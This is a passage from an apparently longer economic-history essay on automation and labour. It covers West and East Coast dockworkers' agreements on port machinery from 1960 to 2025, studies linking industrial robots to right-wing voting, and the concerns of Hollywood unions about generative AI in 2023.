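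Cotton workers waited longer for higher pay, since real pay in the factories rose little between about 1820 and 1850. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been nearly 50 when national wages began to rise steadily, and 64 in 1850. Handloom weaving never recovered, and the number of handloom weavers fell from about 40,000 in 1850 to 3,000 in 1862. The higher wages went mostly to younger people in other jobs.

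## American dockworkers and port machinery, 1960 to 2025

American dockworkers had more bargaining power than the handloom weavers because they could close a port, while almost anyone could learn to weave and buyers could get cloth from the next village. Machines have eliminated most dock work too, but many of the men who held the jobs benefited from the change.

The two American dockworkers' unions took different approaches to port machinery. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), on the Pacific coast, sold employers the right to mechanise in 1960. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) instead insisted on a say over new machines, and in 2025 its members ratified a contract that rules out fully automated equipment until 2030.

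### The docks before 1960

Until a long and bloody strike in 1934, foremen on the Pacific coast picked each day's workers from the men who turned up. Afterwards the union controlled the hiring halls, and its members stopped work so often over small grievances that they largely decided how the job was done. They limited sling loads to 2,100 pounds. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, they also kept crews of eight where two or four men would usually have been enough, so four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

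Machines could already do much of this work. According to IBEW 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves* (2017), a history from a union of utility workers, unloading 10,000 tons of Hawaiian sugar took 6,650 hours of labour when it was in sacks and 1,000 when it was loose. Containers would save far more labour. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the longshore work on one ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after.

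Harry Bridges, who had led the ILWU since its founding, asked its delegates in 1957 whether they wanted to continue their "guerrilla resistance" or be more flexible and "buy specific benefits in return". He favoured the trade and wanted longshoremen to get what they called a "share of the machine". Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, says the union was also under pressure because the high cost of handling cargo was driving coastal freight to trucks and railways, and because it feared the government would step in if it refused to change.

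### The agreement of October 1960

On 18 October 1960, the union and the employers' group agreed to the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (Pacific Maritime Association, 1960). It allowed employers to "utilize labor-saving devices" and barred rules requiring "the hiring of unnecessary men". The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, though employers had to add two or four more when the crew moved cargo by hand. The old limit on sling loads still applied, but only where the crew and the method had not changed.

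An employer introducing a new method had to discuss crew size with the union. If they could not agree, the employer could use the crew it wanted while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. This was a consultation clause, which requires an employer to inform the union and discuss changes but lets the employer decide. The men had to keep working during disputes. For each day of an illegal stoppage, employers could withhold up to $13,650, roughly one day's share of what the employers owed under the deal.

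In return the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million:

$1.5m + (5.5 × $5m) = $29m.

Part of the money backed a wage guarantee. If new methods left a man short of work, the fund would top up his pay to an agreed number of hours a week. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* puts the guarantee at 35 hours at a basic rate of $3.19 an hour, or about $112 a week. It did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. This capped the employers' costs but left the workers with the risk that a recession would reduce their hours or that machines would displace them faster than expected.

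The rest of the fund went mainly to men who retired. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with a lump sum of $7,920, about 71 weeks of guaranteed pay. Or he could retire at 62 and receive the same total in payments of $220 a month for three years, until his ordinary pension began. Employers wanted fewer workers, and paying older men to leave meant the workforce could shrink through retirement and resignation, without dismissals.

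The deal covered "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition". A younger man who gained full registration in 1961 had no claim on the fund, and neither did partially registered men or casual workers hired by the day.

### How the gains were divided

The employers soon had what they wanted. Time described six men unloading a cargo of copra in nine days, a job that had taken 18 men two weeks. Keesling's figures for the whole coast, which count a ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton, show how the work changed:

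| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour (1960 = 100) | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 100 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 140 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 240 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 561 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Between 1960 and 1966 the hourly cost of labour rose about as fast as output per hour, and a ton cost slightly more to move at the end of the period than at the start. The employers' large gains came later. By 1977 consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1960. An hour of labour cost employers a little over 80% more in real terms, but it moved more than five times as much cargo. The table somewhat overstates the saving because it excludes the hours of workers at inland warehouses and factories, who now packed many of the containers.

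Carlsson says that the industry saved approximately $200 million between 1960 and 1966, which would make the $29 million fund about a seventh of the savings. He does not explain how anyone arrived at the $200 million, but Keesling's table allows a check. Keesling takes the hours that each year's cargo would have needed at the productivity of 1960, subtracts the hours actually worked, and prices the difference at that year's hourly cost. This comes to

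saving = labour cost × (output per hour ÷ output per hour in 1960 − 1).

In 1965, for example, labour cost $129.6 million and output per hour was 30.8% above its 1960 level, so the saving was about $40 million. The savings from 1961 to mid-1966 add up to about $128 million, and the fund was a little under a quarter of that. The higher figure may include ships' time saved in port, which Time magazine valued at up to $2,500 a day per ship. On either figure, most of the saving went outside the fund, some of it to the same workers as higher wages. Neither figure allows for the cost of the machines or for improvements that employers would have made without the agreement. Keesling's own total for 1960 to 1977 is $4.1 billion.

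Few members lost their jobs. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) quotes figures from Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967. Registered membership fell 10%, from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970. At the end of the 1970s, Fairley wrote that nobody had been laid off. Average yearly earnings nearly doubled between 1970 and 1977, from $8,626 to $16,410.

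The union was lucky that cargo doubled in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and longshoremen worked more hours in 1969 than in 1960. When the first contract ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million, which the union paid out in bonuses of $1,200 to 10,000 men. The next contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the wage guarantee. Four years later, hours worked fell by 19% in one year.

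Members' complaints in the 1960s were often about too few machines. Men who lifted sacks for a living had good reason to want a forklift once they no longer feared losing their pay to it. But employers had discovered that they could raise output at no cost by hoisting bigger loads, which longshoremen called "Bridges loads". In 1963 Bridges demanded that employers mechanise faster, and the shipping lines hesitated to spend the money. The union filed grievances about the lack of machinery, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches.

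### The workers left out, and the 1971 strike

More than a third of the members voted against the 1960 agreement. The longshoreman and writer Eric Hoffer argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions inherited from an earlier one. In *B Men and Automation*, Weir (1967) argued on behalf of the "B men", regular dockworkers who lacked full registration and had no vote. They paid dues, took the jobs that full members did not want, and did most of the heavy work deep in the holds. Their labour helped pay for other men's retirement bonuses. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them after secret hearings, and more than 80% of those expelled were Black.

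Weir was a fierce opponent of Bridges, and his article reads as one-sided. But he cites the union's own bulletin for a 20% rise in the accident rate in the first year of the agreement, while the rate on the East Coast fell slightly. In 1966, 42% of full members voted against renewing the agreement, and renewal lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle.

In 1971 ILWU members voted 9,317 to 343 to strike, according to Imbagliazzo's *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) says the dispute centred on containers. Longshoremen wanted to pack and unpack them, but warehouse workers in a rival union, the Teamsters, were doing much of that work away from the docks. The longshoremen also wanted guaranteed pay restored, and they objected to "steady men", mostly crane operators, who worked full-time for one company instead of taking turns in the hiring hall.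 Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* says that steady men earned large sums while most of the others got three days' work a week.

The strike closed the ports for 134 days and ended in February 1972. It was interrupted when President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president suspend a strike for 80 days. Full members won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18 hours, but the employers had to pay no more than $5.2 million a year under the guarantee. That was about $350 for each of the 15,000 workers, or two weeks of a full member's guaranteed pay. The employers also agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. The federal Pay Board, which controlled wages at the time, then cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and in May a judge struck down the container tax.

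Boyden blames Bridges for the strike's result. The union had no strike fund, so its members lived on what they earned loading military cargo, which also kept most of the big shipping lines' vessels sailing at a profit. Canadian members of the same union, who had a separate contract, unloaded American freight that went south by truck and rail. Bridges also let the strike restart late. Employers had 230 ships in West Coast ports just before Christmas, but only 47 when the men walked out again in January. Boyden may be unfair to Bridges, who feared that the government would break the strike if he stopped military cargo. Johnston, in a recent journal article, agrees that the strike did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanisation. He describes a generational split, in which younger and more radical longshoremen had not received their share of the gains from mechanisation.

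### The East Coast union

The ILA kept more of its old rules than the ILWU did and went on strike more often. Boyden counts six ILA strikes over roughly two decades in which the ILWU had none, and says that by 1972 the ILA used 18 men for work that 12 did in the west. ILA members also share in the savings through a "container royalty", paid since 1960 on each ton of containerised cargo to make up for the work containers took away.

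None of this saved the jobs. By Fairley's figures, the number of ILA longshoremen fell by 35% between 1960 and 1970, from 27,998 to 18,197, more than three times the rate in the west. Air Freight News presents this as a result of resistance. Resistance may have lost the eastern ports some business, but growing trade with Asia and the war in Vietnam sent cargo to the Pacific whatever the unions did. Over a longer period, the decline was similar on both coasts. Capital & Main reports that the Port of New York and New Jersey once employed 35,000 longshoremen and later only 3,500, who moved far more cargo.

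By 2024 the ILA's contract also had a consent clause, which forbids a new technology until the union agrees to it. The clause barred semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on "workforce protections and staffing levels" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Hyundai's union in South Korea demanded the same kind of power over humanoid robots in 2026. The ILWU, on the West Coast, had no such clause. In 2008 it confirmed the employers' right to use automated equipment in exchange for the work of maintaining it.

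### The 2024 strike and the contract of 2025

In October 2024 the ILA held a three-day strike, its first coast-wide strike since 1977. Reports of the number of strikers range from 20,000 to 45,000, and FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* says the contract covers 24,000 container workers. The employers, who bargain together as the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), offered a 62% raise over six years, about 8.4% a year, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The strikers went back to work, and the two sides gave themselves until 15 January to reach an agreement on automation.

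The pay rise made automation more attractive to employers. Basic pay at the top rate, for 2,000 hours a year, goes from $78,000 to $126,000. A machine that does the same job for $100,000 a year would therefore have cost more than the worker in 2024 but will cost less by 2030. A union that wins a large rise needs strong rules on machines to keep it. The ILA said it would accept neither full automation nor semi-automation that harmed existing jobs.

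The talks broke down in November over semi-automated cranes. In December Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, met the union's leaders and issued a statement against port automation. The two sides returned to the table in January and settled within days, a week before the deadline. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract in February 2025, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). Its main terms on machinery are:

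- Employers may not introduce fully automated terminals or equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", before the contract ends in September 2030.
- Employers must involve the union much earlier, before they buy equipment or software, as Supply Chain Dive reports.
- Both sides must agree on any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they cannot.
- Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including the cranes already in use.
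- Employers must train the union's members on new equipment. This comes from USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), which also keeps the terms of the 2018 contract in force wherever it does not change them.

The union's president, Harold Daggett, exaggerated when he called this "full protections against automation". Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, published shortly before the vote, points out that semi-automated cranes can still spread. At a terminal in New Jersey, cranes move containers part of the way by themselves, and one worker can oversee several of them by video. A conventional crane needs at least one operator, so even with the added job the terminal needs fewer people, and in New Jersey the added workers will maintain the cranes rather than drive them. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to the 116 it already had,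 and the contract requires it to hire people but does not prevent it from adding the cranes. The union's power of consent also falls short of a veto, because an arbitrator can break a deadlock.

The union did better on money. Under the previous contract, employers kept half of the container royalties on cargo above a certain tonnage. Workers now receive all of those royalties, which Labor Notes expects to be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. Longshoremen's royalty income rises with the port's traffic, no matter how few of them the port employs. The union also has a financial interest in busy ports, because it takes 10% of royalties in dues but only 0.9% of ordinary pay.

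Daggett gave Trump "full credit" for the agreement, though he had obvious reasons to flatter an incoming president. The pay rise came in October, when Trump was still a candidate, and President Joe Biden had declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act against the strikers. Trump's support may still have affected the terms on automation. A second strike would have begun five days before he took office, and the employers had little reason to expect him to seek a court order against it after he had publicly sided with the union. The union probably also benefited because USMX, as gCaptain notes, represents foreign shipping lines, which have little support in American politics.

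### The case for automated ports

Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore and need new technology to handle more cargo (Fortune, 2025). AJOT, a trade journal, supports automated terminals because driverless vehicles and cranes can stack containers higher and closer together, and it says fears of job losses are mistaken. Denser stacking helps a port that has run out of land, but it is still disputed whether automated terminals move more cargo per hour than well-run conventional ones.

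Containers are the strongest evidence that port machinery is worth the investment, but they are easily misused to argue for automating cranes. Containers cut the work of handling a ship by more than 90% because nobody had to lift the sacks and boxes one at a time. Automating the crane replaces only some of the few workers who remain, so it is probably closer to "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much.

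The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers, was fairly frank about job losses in its *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), which quotes the West Coast contract's statement that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators". The association wrote it because the Los Angeles branch of the ILWU was trying to stop automation at a terminal by appealing against its building permit. The union had accepted such machines in 2008, but some of its members were now looking for another way to block them. Total employment could still grow if automation brought in enough extra cargo, as growing trade did in the 1960s. Each port would need its own increase, because extra cargo in Virginia does not create work for a crane operator in New Jersey.

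Employers may want automation even where it saves little money. Labor Notes, which sides with the workers, says employers want to reduce human control and weaken strikes. The labour historian Salem Elzway told Fortune (2024) that these disputes are mainly about "worker control of production", and that most workers accept some automation but want a say in how and when it comes. West Coast longshoremen fit this description well, having demanded forklifts in 1963 and struck in 1971 partly over who chose the crane operators.

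### Why dockworkers could win so much

Dockworkers have unusual power because relatively few of them handle a large volume of goods. *Logistics Workers and Unions Before the Logistics Revolution* (2005), a draft book chapter, explains that transport companies cannot stockpile their service before a strike, as carmakers can stockpile cars, and that ports are too expensive to move. A strike mostly hurts the port's customers, who then press the employers and the government to end it.

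Port shutdowns do large damage, although the usual estimates overstate it. The well-known estimate for the ten-day shutdown of the West Coast ports in 2002 was $1 billion a day. An economist quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking thought that importers and exporters recover 75 to 85% of such losses once the ports reopen, which leaves a permanent loss of $150 million to $250 million a day. If all 24,000 container workers were on the ILA's top rate and worked 2,000 hours a year, the full raise of $24 an hour would cost about $1.15 billion a year. Even at 2002 prices, a shutdown of five to eight days would do as much permanent damage, so the raise was a small expense for the economy, though a large one for the employers.

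The dockworkers' raise was affordable because there are so few of them. The same raise for a million warehouse workers would cost $48 billion a year. The unions have also kept control over who may join the trade, which the weavers never managed to do. Time reported that 25,000 people applied for 2,600 openings on the West Coast docks in one year. A bargain based on attrition mostly hurts people who would have been hired later, who have no vote in the union and often don't know they have lost anything.

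Dockworkers have less bargaining power when cargo can bypass their ports or the government wants the ports open. During the ILWU's 1971 strike, shippers diverted cargo through Canada, military cargo kept moving, a court order interrupted the strike, and federal wage controls limited raises. The union gained little, although its strike lasted more than forty times as long as the ILA's in 2024. In the ILA's dispute, the U.S. president would not intervene, the president-elect supported the union, and employers were rich after a shipping boom.

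In November 2026, about 250 watchmen who control the gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach nearly went on strike. They make up 2% of the workers there, but the employers said the watchmen could disrupt terminals that handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November.

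## Industrial robots and voting in Europe and the United States

When industrial robots spread through car plants and metalworks in the 1990s and 2000s, the people whose work they took over rarely went on strike against them. Most factory workers lacked dockworkers' power to close a port, and few had contracts that gave them a say over new machines. But they could vote, unlike most of the Luddites. Several studies suggest that the spread of robots led some of them to vote further to the right, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and few of these voters seem to have been asking for limits on robots.

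An industrial robot works without a human operator, and its owner can reprogram it for different manual jobs, such as welding, painting and packing, so looms and cranes do not count. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers in the country, and west European firms added 1.6. Carmakers owned 38% of the robots.

### What robots did to jobs and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, local labour markets that together cover the mainland United States. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it had:

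exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry).

If a tenth of the jobs in a zone are in an industry that adds 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry there adds any, the zone's exposure is 2.

American firms might buy robots because of some local trouble that also costs jobs, such as a labour dispute. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1970 and the growth of robots in those industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. European robots serve as the instrument, as clay soil did in the study of threshing machines. The method would mislead if something else had hit the same industries in every rich country at once. Chinese competition is the obvious candidate,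 but it mostly hurt different industries from the ones that bought robots. Jobs and wages in the exposed zones had also followed much the same path as elsewhere between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and building firms whose customers had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a smaller national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. The national figure is less certain, since it depends on a model of how the zones trade with one another. At one more robot per thousand workers, it equals about one American job in 300, a small loss for the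 whole economy but a large one for the towns that made cars.

Output grew slightly faster in the industries that automated, but the gains did not go to their workers. Across 19 industries, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the labour share. Manufacturing added seven robots per thousand workers on average, which implies a fall of 5.6 points and a total wage bill about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. These are correlations, and rough ones because the comparison covers only 19 industries.

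Germany had far more robots than the United States for its size, yet apparently lost no jobs to them overall. Dauth and colleagues found that each robot there eliminated about two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs offset the loss, according to summaries in *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction* and *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China*. This may be partly because Germany makes robots as well as using them. It exported more than six times as much robot equipment per worker as the United States, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures.

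### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

In the United States, the voters who moved most strongly towards Donald Trump in 2016 were white people without degrees, many of them in industrial states where robots had taken over factory work. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) tested whether robots contributed to this shift. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the rise in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012 with the growth in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015, using a measure of exposure similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

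Before any adjustment, a county whose exposure rose by one robot per thousand workers moved 2.0 points further towards the Republicans. Much of this comes from other differences between counties. The figure fell to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues compared counties only within the same state and controlled for education, race, age, unemployment, the size of the manufacturing sector, Chinese imports and jobs that firms could move abroad.

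They then used two instruments. The first combines each area's industries in 1980 with the growth of robots in American industries. It raises the estimate to 1.3 points (with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 2.1), the figure they prefer. But it still relies on American robot purchases, so something peculiar to the American car industry, for example, could have driven both the robots and the votes. The second uses robot growth in ten European countries, which should deal with that problem better. But it predicts American exposure so poorly within states that its estimate, 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, is too imprecise to be useful.

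If robots added 1.3 points, they would account for about a fifth of the Republican gain in the average county. Frey and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if exposure to robots had risen less before the election. The table shows Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton as a percentage of votes.

| | Actual result | Rise 10% smaller | Rise 75% smaller | Rise 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
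| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 290–248 | 280–258 | 260–278 |

In Michigan, for example, the table implies that exposure had risen by about 1.6 robots per thousand workers. If the rise had been a tenth smaller, Trump would have received 0.21 points less (1.3 × 0.16) and Clinton 0.21 points more. His lead would have shrunk by 0.42 points, more than the 0.22 points by which he won the state.

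Clinton wins the presidency only in the last column, because there she carries Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, or a few hundred ballots. The table implies that exposure in Pennsylvania had risen by only about 0.3 robots per thousand workers, less than in three quarters of American counties. The state flips because the result was so close that almost anything that helped Trump slightly could have decided it. If the true effect is 0.5 points instead of 1.3, Clinton wins Michigan but loses the other two states and the election. The claim that robots swung the election is therefore much less well supported than the claim that they won Trump some votes.

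Even the smaller claim implies that about two votes changed for every job lost, if one robot per thousand workers eliminates six local jobs per thousand and changes 13 votes per thousand. Lower wages, frightened colleagues and relatives, and declining towns could plausibly explain the difference. The estimate could also reflect some other grievance of manufacturing areas. The main tables account for imports from China but not from Mexico, even though Trump talked about Mexico constantly.

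### Exposure to robots and the radical right in western Europe

A county can move to the right even if its displaced workers don't, because their neighbours may change their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore looked at individuals in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They used official labour force data and the European Social Survey, in which people report how they voted. An earlier version of the paper covers 14 countries from 1993 to 2016.

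To measure a person's exposure to robots, Anelli and colleagues estimated which occupations someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have had in the same region before robots spread. They did not use the person's current job, because robots may already have pushed the person out of a better one. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it, and combined the result with the pace at which the country was adopting robots at the time of the election. A former welder who now guards a warehouse would therefore still count as exposed, and more so when his country was adopting robots quickly.

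Men who left school early may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, so the method depends heavily on differences in robot adoption between countries and years. Governments and unions can influence how fast a country adopts robots, so the 2019 version uses adoption in other countries as an instrument.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked. Average support in the sample was only about 5%, so this is a large difference, roughly 3% versus 7%. The gap between the most and least exposed people was just over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002, where exposure was much more unequal.

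People more exposed to robots were also less likely to have a permanent contract, rated their economic situation worse, and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link between exposure and voting remained after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration, traditional values and worries about status. These controls may be too strict, because if robots make people anxious about their status and that anxiety changes their vote, holding anxiety constant removes part of the effect of robots.

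The radical left also gained from exposure to automation, but PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) puts the effect at about a third of that on the radical right. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that automation was one of many causes of the realignment. His co-author Colantone is fairly optimistic about automation, at least compared with trade. He argues that imports from low-wage countries ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to prosper and stay where they are, so governments could tax their profits to help the people who lose out.

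### The workers who gained

Voters who benefit from new technology get less attention than those who lose from it, but there may be more of them. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed 61,071 British workers between 1997 and 2017, using a survey that interviewed the same people every year. They measured technology as the value of computers, software and communications equipment per employee in each industry. They compared each worker only with the same worker in other years in the same industry, so lasting traits such as family background or personality cannot explain the results. As a check, they used American investment in the same industries as an instrument, and the effects were in the same direction and mostly larger.

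An extra £1,000 of this equipment per worker raised a graduate's take-home pay by about £770 a year and cut the pay of a worker with no qualifications by about £310. It also raised the less qualified worker's chance of being unemployed a year later, but only from about 3.3% to 3.5%. People with higher qualifications, who clearly gained, made up 39% of workers in 2015. Another 22% had finished upper secondary school, and their pay rose slightly along with their risk of unemployment. About 20% of workers clearly lost out.

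Among graduates, the same £1,000 raised support for the Conservatives by about 0.6 points and support for whichever party was in government by 1.5. It also made them more likely to vote. Most of these effects appeared after 2010, when the Conservatives were in power and graduates could reward the government and vote for lower taxes at the same time. Investment in buildings or ordinary machinery had no such effects, so the pattern can't be explained simply by workers in thriving industries liking the government.

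Gallego and colleagues found some sign that workers without qualifications turned to the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union and reduce immigration. But these workers made up only about 4% of the sample in the years when the survey recorded support for the party, and the estimate is very imprecise. The study found no clear gain for Labour among either group.

These results are compatible with those on robots because office software and welding robots affect different people. More than 90% of Britain's robots in 2017 were in manufacturing. The British study probably also misses some of the anger, because its main comparison covers people who still have jobs. Its results explain why technology that harms a fifth of workers need not produce a majority against it, since the losers can move towards populists while a larger group moves towards the government.

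### Losing status without losing a job

Most workers in routine jobs did not lose them. In Britain, according to earlier research cited by Gallego and colleagues, the number of these jobs fell mainly because employers did not replace people who retired, much as on the docks after 1960. The remaining workers kept their pay, but their occupation shrank and its prospects got worse.

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that follow the same people over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. He argues that routine workers turned to the populist right more to defend their position in society than because of actual hardship (summarised in the Institute for the Future of Work's *The declining middle*). A skilled machine operator who once ranked well above a cleaner may feel the loss of status even if his wage has not changed.

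The Institute for the Future of Work also summarises a study of 11 countries by Im and colleagues, in which the radical right did best among people who were just about managing and feared a decline. Those already in hardship were more likely to give up on politics. *Dualization and electoral realignment* similarly argues that right-wing populists recruit industrial workers who were once well protected, while unemployed people and insecure service workers mostly abstain. This may be why Germany's stable total number of jobs did not prevent a political reaction.

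Fear of losing status is hard to separate from fear of losing money. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* reports that when one member of a household has a high risk of unemployment, both members become more likely to support the far right. The paper treats unemployment risk as a threat to status, but the partner's own job is safe, and it seems at least as likely that the couple are worried about losing income.

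*Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) finds that educated people who feel vulnerable to new technology also lean towards right-wing populists, and suggests that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian. The study relies on how vulnerable people say they feel, so the causation could run the other way, and people who already distrust the modern world may report more fear of technology. If the finding holds, a degree does less to prevent this political reaction than the British results imply, and software that can do graduates' work could turn some of the government's supporters against it.

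### Why voters chose limits on trade and immigration

Many of these workers chose candidates who promised tariffs and less immigration, neither of which stops a factory from buying robots. A tariff can even encourage it, because a firm that brings production back from a low-wage country has more reason to automate. One would expect workers threatened by machines to vote for limits on machines, or for higher taxes and benefits to share the gains. In the British study, however, the least qualified workers became slightly less favourable to state intervention in the economy when their industries bought more computers.

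Workers may have blamed trade for job losses caused by automation, because a factory that moves to Mexico is easier to see and resent than a robot that lets a firm hire three fewer people a year. Buzzelli, who compared how workers perceive the risks from automation and from trade, doubts that they were rationally choosing the policies that would protect them best, and thinks status explains their views better. Workers also knew more about automation than the theory of misplaced blame requires. In a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans cited by Frey and colleagues, 35% gave replacement by technology as a reason they were out of work and 32% gave jobs going overseas. An experiment could help settle the matter by telling workers that machines took most of the jobs in their industry. Misplaced blame was important if they then lose interest in tariffs, but not if they want tariffs just as much.

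Voters who wanted limits on automation also had no major candidate to vote for. Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016, and British party manifestos barely discussed it. Yet 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2017 that there should be limits on how many jobs firms can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper.

Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump campaigned more in areas with more robots late in the 2016 race, and that Clinton did not. Their results table gives about 0.8 extra visits in October for each additional robot per thousand workers, though their introduction gives 1.03. The effect over the whole campaign is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many of these areas were also in closely fought states that Trump had good reason to visit anyway. What he said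 there is more informative than how often he visited. In a Pennsylvania town in June, he accused politicians of "moving our jobs, our wealth and our factories to Mexico and overseas". If the puzzle arises because no candidate promised to limit machines, one who did should do well in the same places.

Some of the voters may have wanted to punish the government. The Democrats held the White House in 2016, so a vote against them looks the same in the data as a vote for the right. The 2020 election, when Trump was president, provides a test. If workers exposed to robots vote against whoever is in office, the places that swung towards him in 2016 should have swung back. The European results are harder to explain this way, since voters there had several opposition parties and still favoured the radical right over the radical left.

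If workers are reacting to a loss of status, redistribution would not help much, because benefits replace income but not status. Gallego and colleagues suggest that poorly qualified workers may instead see immigrants and other claimants as rivals for scarce benefits, and so want welfare only for people like themselves. To isolate the effect of status, researchers need to compare people who have the same job and income but have fallen from different positions. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025) takes this approach in 11 west European countries, separating the effect of falling below one's parents' class from the effect of belonging to either class.

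Stanig suspects that the reaction to automation favoured the right partly because unions had declined. A strong union tells its members who is getting the profits from a machine and gives them a way to demand a share, as the West Coast longshoremen did in 1960. Without one, angry workers may turn instead to a politician who blames foreigners. Stanig and his colleagues were collecting figures on union membership by industry and region to test this. If he is right, workers equally exposed to automation should move less towards the radical right where unions are strong.

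## Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors had strong unions, which many factory workers lacked when their employers brought in robots. Both groups went on strike in 2023, and their demands included limits on generative AI, software that learns patterns from existing text, images or sound and uses them to produce new material. The writers belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors to SAG-AFTRA, which also represents voice artists, stunt performers and broadcasters. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming companies. The resulting contracts have detailed rules on AI, most of which set a price for using a person's work. Only a few of the rules protect jobs.

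### What writers and actors feared

A screenwriter usually earns more for a first draft than for a rewrite. Writers feared that a studio would use software to write a poor script and then hire one of them to fix it at the lower rate, even if the writer had to start again. They could also lose credit, which affects their residuals, the payments they get when a company reuses their work. A television writer who adapts existing material, such as a novel, has traditionally received a smaller credit and about two thirds of the usual fixed residual. By the WGA's figures for 2026, the difference is about $10,300 in the first year for a one-hour episode on the largest streaming services. A studio that could count a chatbot's draft as source material might have saved that much on every episode.

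John August, a screenwriter on the guild's negotiating committee, gave a further reason in *My history with AI* (2023): writers did not want studios to feed their scripts into software that would generate "new" versions of them.

Actors were worried about copies of their faces and voices. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) accuses the studios of wanting to scan an extra, pay for half a day's work, and then use the likeness for any purpose, forever, without consent. The union made this accusation through an imaginary conversation, published in the first week of its strike, and the studios denied proposing this. But the fear was reasonable, because a studio that owned a library of scanned extras would have little reason to hire a crowd again.

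### How much of the 2023 strikes was about AI

The writers walked out on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal 145 days later, on 24 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors' strike began in July and lasted 118 days by SAG-AFTRA's count, ending on 9 November. The two strikes overlapped for about ten weeks.

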